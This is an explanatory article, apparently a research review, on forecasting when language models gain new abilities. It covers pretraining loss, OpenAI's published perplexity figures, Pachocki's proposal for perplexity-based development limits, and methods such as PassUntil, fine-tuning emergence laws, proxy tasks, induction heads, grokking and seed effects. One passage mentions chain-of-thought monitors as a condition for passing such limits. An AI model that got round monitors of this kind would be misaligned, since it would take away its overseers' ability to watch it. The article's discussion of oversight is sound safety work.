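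The BoolQ result suggests that researchers could avoid some of the irregularity by designing better experiments, and Lourie and colleagues say their conclusion applies to current practice. Krajewski and colleagues got good forecasts on all or nearly all of their 12 benchmarks by using one training recipe, choosing popular tests and leaving out scores near chance. A forecaster who can't do these things will probably make less accurate forecasts.

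Even a controlled experiment on a small model can lead to a wrong forecast for a large one. Near the end of pretraining, Meta added practice questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics test, to the training data. This improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's results by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

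### Why equal loss can mean equal ability

Loss tracks ability more consistently when every model learns from the same data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and type of network. They tested checkpoints from the three longest runs, taken about every 43 billion tokens, on 12 sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner.

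On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was much the same for all four, despite differences in language, subject and type of answer. The jumps on MMLU and C-Eval are the ones that remained under smoother measures.

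Later work has relaxed the conditions. According to a 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues on small-scale experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same pretraining data and loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence", but add that the abilities can still be hard to predict.

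The training data has to stay the same because a given loss can reflect different knowledge. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels might have the same average loss on some mixture of the two, but we would expect the first to be better at programming. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that scores on many standard tests depend strongly on how well the words in the training text match those in the test, even when the match is measured only by how often each word occurs.

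The correspondence between loss and ability is useful to forecasters. If a company has tested one model at a loss of 2.0, it can use that model's scores to predict those of a differently shaped model that reaches 2.0 on the same data. But it has no such scores for a loss that no model has reached.

Training a small model for longer is not enough to find out which abilities a larger model will have at a lower loss. By Hoffmann's published constants, a model with 1 billion parameters could not get its loss below about 2.04 even with unlimited text, whereas Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.94. The small model would therefore not show any ability that first appears at a loss between those two figures.

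Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the four harder sets of tasks. A researcher with only these 28 models would have had accurate curves for eight sets of tasks and flat lines for the other four, with no sign that the flat lines would turn upwards at a loss of 2.2.

The format of the questions didn't indicate which tasks would have a threshold either. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice exam questions much like MMLU's, yet scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that some sets of tasks have thresholds because they are harder, which is plausible. But a forecaster can't work out from difficulty alone whether the threshold will be at a loss of 2.2 or 1.8.

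### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made this problem public with figures from the company's own models. Its author, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued that pretraining loss is the best guide to AI progress. He described pretraining as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

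According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out snapshot of its own code. The table gives the losses and the abilities that Pachocki associated with them.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
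| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (not yet reached when he wrote) | About 2.0 | More such abilities, not specified |

The mathematics example is the most specific. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single thread of its internal chat. The timing alone can't show that the lower loss was responsible, because the new model may also have differed from the previous one in its post-training.

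Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He based his expectation about the range from 0.68 to 0.7 on the earlier pattern, in which lower losses brought new abilities. The next step down is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the expectation seems reasonable. But it is almost impossible to score as a forecast, because he named no task or success rate and some new ability would probably appear in that range anyway.

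Pachocki also expected the loss to fall faster. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's curve had already steepened in 2026, which the company attributed mostly to long-term investment in research and computation and only partly to automation. Pachocki thought that AI systems might find simple improvements to pretraining that people had missed for years, and that these could start coming in large numbers as soon as 2027.

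He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

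### Objections to using loss as a yardstick

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies use different training data and different held-out text, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on the data.

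How much progress each step in the series represents depends on the floor, which is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.5, but 64 per cent if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so ability might still grow a great deal even if the floor is only slightly below the current loss.

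Zvi Mowshowitz collected other people's responses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart, and Pachocki's admission supports him. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to every forecast, because OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's score on a coding test that smaller models could already partly do. But nobody seems to have predicted, for example, that a model with a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would solve open mathematics problems.

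The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted to using only a small amount of held-out data. A more specific concern was that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer from cl100k, used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, used by GPT-4o.

Meta's change of tokenizer shows how large this effect can be. On a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94, so a 1,000-character text becomes about 315 tokens with the old tokenizer and 254 with the new one. If two models predict the whole text equally well, with a total loss of 300, the loss per token is 0.95 with the old tokenizer and 1.18 with the new one. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76.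 The effect on OpenAI's code could be much smaller, but if o200k did use fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4.

Researchers can fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a score that adjusts for the tokenizer. Differences in the data are harder to correct for. In an explainer on perplexity, Sebastian Raschka notes that low perplexity on news articles does not guarantee low perplexity on source code or medical text. A company that trained its models on more code would probably get a lower loss on OpenAI's snapshot without its models improving equally at everything else. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS, and researchers at Google DeepMind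 said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Even within OpenAI, the series doesn't meet the condition under which loss and ability correlate. The company kept the test text the same, but it almost certainly changed the training data between GPT-3.5 and its 2026 models. The chart also shows nearly the same loss for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, although almost three years separate them. He attributes most of the progress in between to post-training and reasoning. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected very little progress in those years.

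Several people who track AI progress still welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. A colleague, posting as Tenobrus, was unsure it was the right one but preferred it to training computation. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too, and thought the change from one model to the next within a company mattered more at first than comparisons between companies.

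If the next abilities are unknown, a limit on loss has a clear advantage, because a company can apply it without first listing them. Other limits would also be needed, since a company could stay above the agreed loss and still make its models much more capable through post-training. Choosing the number would also be difficult. The published series shows roughly where some abilities appeared in one company's models, but it can't be used to predict whether the next dangerous ability will appear at a loss of 0.70, at 0.74 or not until much later.

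## Finding a signal when smaller models score zero

Du and colleagues' 28 small models all scored close to chance on MMLU and three other sets of tasks, so there was no trend to extend to a larger model. Forecasters have the same problem with any task that every existing model fails, and those are often the tasks people most want to know about. According to Berti and colleagues, a study of BIG-bench by Ye and colleagues found that emergent abilities were still somewhat predictable, though less so than other abilities.

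A model that scores zero on a task may still have some ability that the score doesn't show. It might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, or need only a little training on the task. It might assign a fairly high probability to each step of a solution that it could not have written. A flat score can also be an average of questions on which models are improving and questions on which they are getting worse. Researchers have built a forecasting method on each of these possibilities.

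### Making many more attempts

If a model's true success rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will fail all of 100 attempts. In 100,000 attempts it should succeed about ten times, and usually between 4 and 16. If a larger model's true rate is 1 in 1,000, testing each model 100 times will probably show zero successes for both, while testing each 100,000 times will show a roughly tenfold improvement.

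*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a procedure called PassUntil. A program generates answers to a question one at a time, checks each one, and stops once *r* answers have passed. The estimated success rate is *r*/K, where K is the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and usually stopped at 100,000 attempts if too few answers had passed. With so few successes, the estimate is rough and tends to be too high. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the program stops at the second success, the estimates average about 2 in 10,000.

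They then fitted the curve

success rate = e<sup>−cN<sup>−α</sup></sup>

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Krajewski and colleagues' curve has the same form, with computation in place of parameters, but they had to leave out runs that scored close to chance.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code alone and one on a mixture of code and other text. In each series, they fitted the curve to the six smaller models (0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters) and used it to predict the results of the largest (2.4 billion). For the code-only series on HumanEval, c was 3.54 and α was 0.29, with N in billions. The curve predicted a success rate of about 6.5 per cent for the largest model, which scored 5.99 per cent.

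A single curve for the whole test can predict poorly because questions differ in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4 per cent for the smallest model to 80 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate was 0.8 per cent. The average mostly reflects the easy problem, which has little room left to improve. Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate curve to each question. If a question had too few successes for this, they predicted the loss on its reference answer and converted that into a success rate, using the relationship they had measured on easier questions.

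| Test and training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first forecast was off by 0.05 per cent of the true value, which must be partly luck. The other forecasts from separate curves were off by 3, 2 and 19 per cent. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emoji, the single curve did better. These are still good forecasts of very low success rates. But the largest model had only about 2.5 times the training computation of the next largest, and on two of the tests it failed more than 99 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same curves would predict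 the rise to a useful success rate.

At such low success rates, accidental successes can also distort the results. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 films from Emoji Movie because their titles are common words, such as "Big", which models of every size produce by chance. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and hides small improvements. It also needs an inexpensive and reliable way to check answers. A program can check 100,000 pieces of code, but running 100,000 laboratory protocols would be impractical.

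Some abilities also improve faster than the curve predicts. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

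Hu and colleagues proved that, under their formula, the need to get several steps right cannot explain the acceleration, because it makes progress slow down. Progress is quick while the easy steps improve, then slows when the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal ways of solving a task, with one producing the early successes and another, which improves faster with size, later overtaking it. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the results better, but it also had more constants to adjust, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial. If they are right, even a very accurate measurement of the early successes could miss the mechanism that later takes over.

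### Training small models on the task

A model that fails at a task even with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on a few hundred. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to estimate when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

They began by fine-tuning checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data from the task. For each amount, they described the score as a flat line that turns upwards at a threshold:

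score = A × max(T − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score before any improvement, A is the slope afterwards, and T is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning raises T, so weaker models can do the task, and more data raises it further. Snell and colleagues described this shift with an "emergence law":

T = k(ln D)<sup>α</sup> + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They fitted all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted threshold for models that have had no fine-tuning.

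For example, suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.75. With 5,000 fine-tuning examples, improvement begins at a loss of about 2.18, and with 500 it begins at about 2.06. Extending the law down to five examples gives about 1.83. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.0 would see it fail with five examples in the prompt but succeed after fine-tuning on 500. The forecaster could then predict that an ordinary prompt will start to work at a loss of about 1.83.

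Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical). With ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four tests, while the larger models had begun to improve by the end of training. The researchers fitted the law to the small model's checkpoints and used the larger models only to find the true thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, and some were much closer.

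They then removed the small model's later checkpoints to find out how early they could have made a successful prediction. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability was trained with 4.3 times as much computation as the models used in the earliest successful forecast. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These factors depend on counting any error below 0.1 as a success, which is fairly generous. With either set of constants for Hoffmann's formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters on the same text lowers the loss by about 0.1. A forecast could therefore be off by more than a factor of four in computation and still count as a success. The forecasts also did not improve steadily as the researchers added checkpoints. On GSM8K, one forecast just missed the cutoff even though an earlier one, based on weaker models, had met it.

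Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. On APPS, a difficult programming test, Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost no problems on the first attempt: 0.04 per cent for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 0.16 per cent for the 70-billion version. Fine-tuning shifted the threshold here too. They used the law to predict that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 per cent range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a much larger model trained on the same data, which rules out later models trained on different data.

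The method has a more immediate use in choosing training data. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different collection of text. Snell and colleagues used only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to predict, correctly, that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They measured the loss of both versions on the same outside text.

This method requires solved examples of the task, which would be unwise to collect for some dangerous abilities. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They expect the method to work less well for software agents, which have to combine many skills.

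### Measuring something related

If models can't do a task at all, a forecaster can measure how well they do another task that tends to correlate with it. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing such "proxy tasks" systematically and tested the idea on tool use, the ability to call outside programs. Zhang, Yan and colleagues set out a full version in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026).

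A good proxy should track the target ability across many models. Zhang and colleagues took published scores for 34 models on 42 candidate tests and calculated how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking on tool use. Programming, mathematics and other reasoning tests matched most closely. But small models' early scores on several of these tests were too unstable to use, so the researchers used six easier ones, mostly in reading and inference.

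A proxy's scores should also reflect real differences between models more than noise. Zhang and colleagues trained one group of small models on different collections of text, and a second group on different random samples of the same collection. They then divided the variance of the first group's scores by the variance of the second's. The ratio was 57 for C3, a Chinese reading test, but 0.88 for OCNLI, a Chinese inference test, so the choice of text affected OCNLI scores no more than chance did. The final prediction is a weighted average of the proxy scores, with more weight on tests that do well on both measures.

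They tested the proxies on models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. At each size they compared six training recipes, which make 15 pairs, and predicted which recipe in each pair would give better tool use after fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter models, after 0.5 trillion of 3.6 trillion training tokens, the proxies put 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order. The other three pairs were tied because their recipes differed only in a change to the learning rate near the end of training, so the runs were still identical. By the end of pretraining, the proxies got zero to two of the 15 pairs wrong, depending on the model size and the tool-use test. Ranking the same models by perplexity got 6 to 10 wrong, about as many as random guessing would.

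This helps a developer choose a recipe, but it doesn't predict how well a model will score, or when or at what scale the ability will appear. It also doesn't quite solve the original problem, because to choose the proxies, Zhang and colleagues needed scores from models that could already use tools. If no model can do a task, nobody can calculate which tests correlate with it.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a way to measure progress on the task itself. The researchers give a model an expert-written solution and look at the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. The expert's next token might rank 300th among one model's predictions and fourth among a larger model's. Neither model would be likely to write that token, but counting how often the expert's token ranks in the top five would show the improvement.

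The researchers combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example by how rare they are, which gave 80 proxy metrics. In one test they ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They used some of the models' scores on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, then predicted the ranking on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. For loss on ordinary web text, it was only 0.36.

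Another test used the metrics to predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. With small models that took about 1/100,000 of the large model's computation, the best metric put more than 85 per cent of pairs of collections in the right order. Ranking the collections equally well by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more computation.

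The researchers forecast actual scores for only one training run, that of OLMo-3-7B. They used the first 80,000 steps to predict scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The typical error averaged 2.4 percentage points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with the loss and 5.5 with computation. They did not forecast scores on the hard benchmarks in this way, or test the method on software agents. No metric was best in every setting, so a forecaster also needs some results to help choose one.

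The expert can be a person, so researchers could in principle apply the method to a task that people can do but no AI system can. They can't apply it to an unsolved mathematics problem, because nobody has a solution to show the model.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

A test score can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

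| Model | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Third | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

The overall score looks like a sudden jump after a long period without change, although both groups had been changing all along.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a pattern like this in 56 models' results on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They scored the answers with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and sorted the questions by how well models too small to show the jump had done on them. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. The jump came roughly when performance on the easiest questions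 began to rise again.

One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't" flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four, and 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses at random. This plausibly explains why performance on some hard questions falls before it rises.

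However, sorting questions by difficulty might itself produce part of the pattern. Models of similar size tend to find the same questions easy. If researchers call a question easy because models across a range of sizes had a high average score on it, the models in the middle of that range will tend to look best, and scores will fall off towards either end. On hard questions, the effect is reversed. Difficulty ratings from human examinees would be a useful check.

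Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and uses only models smaller than those at which accuracy jumps. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both curves to larger models, and averages them. A straight line fitted to the same small models then converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

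Wu and Lo had the benefit of hindsight, though. They located the jump by eye, using the larger models' results, and this determined which models counted as small. They also chose the shapes of the curves to suit the pattern they had seen. The easy group's curve was a fifth-degree polynomial, which can change direction up to four times and can be very inaccurate when extended beyond the data. A forecaster with only the small models' results would not know whether the jump was close. The method is also limited to multiple-choice tests for now.

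*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a related procedure that avoids some of this hindsight. The procedure groups questions by how a series of small models performs on them, sets the number of groups automatically, and doesn't use the large model's results to form the groups.

### Choosing between the methods

The best method depends mostly on what the forecaster has available.

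| Method | What the forecaster needs | What researchers predicted | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | A cheap automatic check and a low chance of guessing right | Success rate | About 2.5 times the computation |
| Fine-tuning | Solved examples to train on | Loss at which improvement begins | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |
| Proxy tasks | Other models that can already do the task | Ranking of training recipes | From 14% of the way through pretraining |
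| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions | Rankings, and scores within one run | About 18 times the training steps for scores |
| Splitting by difficulty | Multiple-choice questions and many models | Accuracy after the jump | No figure given |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because predicting a score 18 times further into one training run is a different problem from predicting the threshold for a larger model. The fine-tuning experiment is the clearest test of forecasting when models still score at or near chance. Its lead of about four times the computation could give a developer some warning before the next model. That is far smaller than the factor of a thousand in OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, but OpenAI started from problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

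A forecaster could also combine the methods. For a programming task, they might sample 100,000 attempts from each small model, fine-tune the same models, and compare the forecasts from the two methods. A large disagreement would be a good reason not to rely on either forecast.

All of these methods require someone to name the task first. Automatic checks, training examples and expert solutions are made for a particular task, and proxy tasks are chosen for a particular target. Even *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which looks for early signs within a single training run, limits its claims to named abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

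## Abilities that appear suddenly during training

If a model's score has risen steadily from one checkpoint to the next, a forecaster can reasonably extend the trend to the end of the run. But some abilities appear within a short stretch of training, after the score has hardly changed for a long time. To predict these, a forecaster would need some other sign that the ability was developing, perhaps from inside the network.

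### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change involves attention heads, which are components of transformers, the usual type of language model. For each token, an attention head gives a weight to every token so far, then combines their information in proportion to the weights and passes on the result.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The first head has already added information to each token about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the other head, called the induction head, gives most weight to tokens with that mark and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. An induction head needs the first head's output, so an ordinary network with only one layer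 can't form one. The pair also works on random tokens that never appeared together in training.

The researchers analysed 34 transformers during training and measured how much easier the 500th token of a passage was to predict than the 50th, as a rough gauge of in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. The later token's advantage in probability therefore grew from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for a large model is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. The change was big enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss.

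For small models, there is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement. Removing them took away much of the in-context learning, and a modification that let one layer do what normally takes two made the improvement appear in one-layer models too. For large models, the evidence is only a correlation, based on about 15 checkpoints per run.

When an ability appears depends on how the model is trained. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time.

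### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a much longer delay. They trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again from 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1. They gave the network half of the possible equations and tested it on the rest.

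The network got almost all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving equations it hadn't seen until step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it solved nearly all of them. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. Anyone who tested the network at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had memorised the answers and learned nothing general. The loss on the unseen equations would have supported this conclusion, because it got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000.

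The delay grew sharply as the amount of data fell. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network had between 25 and 30 per cent of the equations, it needed 40 to 50 per cent more steps for each percentage point removed, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make the wait five to eight times as long. On some other operations, the network never got beyond memorising within the time allowed.

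*From Approximation to Emergence* describes one explanation for these sudden jumps. At first the network fits the training examples while its internal features barely change. The features then slowly come to reflect the structure of the problem, and accuracy on new examples jumps once the features are good enough to use. If this is right, someone who measured the features could see progress long before accuracy improved.

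Grokking is probably an unusual case, though. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen, so it depends heavily on the training set-up. In grokking, the ability also appears after the training loss has stopped falling, whereas the formation of induction heads lowers that loss.

### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

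The average loss can hide a sudden change on one task. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the whole smooth loss curve may be made up of such changes. In this account, a model learns a very large number of separate skills or facts, called quanta. Each is either learned or not, and models learn the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose the usefulness of the skills falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first skill then accounts for 61 per cent of the avoidable loss, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. After the model has learned the first ten skills, 5.8 per cent of the avoidable loss remains, and after the first hundred, 0.6 per cent. The remaining loss follows a regular curve, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

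Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test this. It had 500 subtasks, and some appeared far more often than others. In each subtask, the model had to determine whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The loss dropped at one particular model size on a few tokens, but it improved at several sizes on most. They think this is because predicting most tokens draws on several skills at once. That is possible, but gradual improvement in a single skill would look much the same. Even if the account is right, a forecaster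 would have to know which skills an ability requires and how often the training text calls for them.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that near the model size at which an ability appears, the random seed alone can determine whether a training run acquires it.

In an invented example with 100 runs at each size, a run scores 90 per cent if it acquires the ability and zero if it does not.

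| Model size | Runs that acquire the ability | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40 | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60 | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 90 | 81% | 90% |

The average rises fairly steadily, although no run at any size scores near 36 or 54 per cent. A researcher who trained one model of each size would most likely see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and might report a sudden jump between medium and large. The researcher would also have a 13 per cent chance of seeing 0, 90, 0 and 90, which looks like noise.

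Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small models that they trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the proportion of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size than the jump, below which no run succeeded and just above which a few did.

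Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so the researchers took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above that level. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the runs shared most of their starting parameters and differed largely in whether they had learned the answer format.

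The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers instead, so the scoring rule had not created them. The distribution of pretraining loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. A developer could predict that loss very accurately and still not know which group the next model would fall into.

Larger models do not always learn the correct rule. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test sentences showed which one a model had learned. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent, using neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they applied the wrong rule every time.

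A forecast for a single large run should therefore give both the chance that the model acquires the ability and the score to expect if it does. Estimating that chance takes many runs. If three out of ten small models succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

### When abilities arrive in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this from whether an ability arrives to when it arrives. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks were simple: repeating a string of numbers, finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. For each task, they used one prompt and looked for the first checkpoint at which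 the model gave the right token the highest probability.

On the number-repeating task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size succeeded at very different points in training, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the right token usually stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

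The jump coincided with a change in the attention patterns, the weights that heads give to earlier tokens. On the number-repeating task, for example, one head switched from spreading its attention almost evenly to concentrating on the previous token, and another began to pick out the token to copy. To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers copied them from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, without changing that checkpoint's parameters. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads enabled the earlier checkpoint to do the task, so it evidently already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

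This is good evidence about the cause of the jump, but it gives forecasters no warning, because the patterns came from a model that could already do the task and the researchers chose the heads that helped most on the same prompt. The exact timing also varied between prompts for the same task. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether more complicated abilities appear in the same way.

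Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on cellular automata, where each cell's next colour depends on three cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right three cells, the models learned almost at once. Learning to find the relevant information in a long input seems to be the slow part, which fits Muşat and colleagues' result on input length.

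### Forecasting from a precursor

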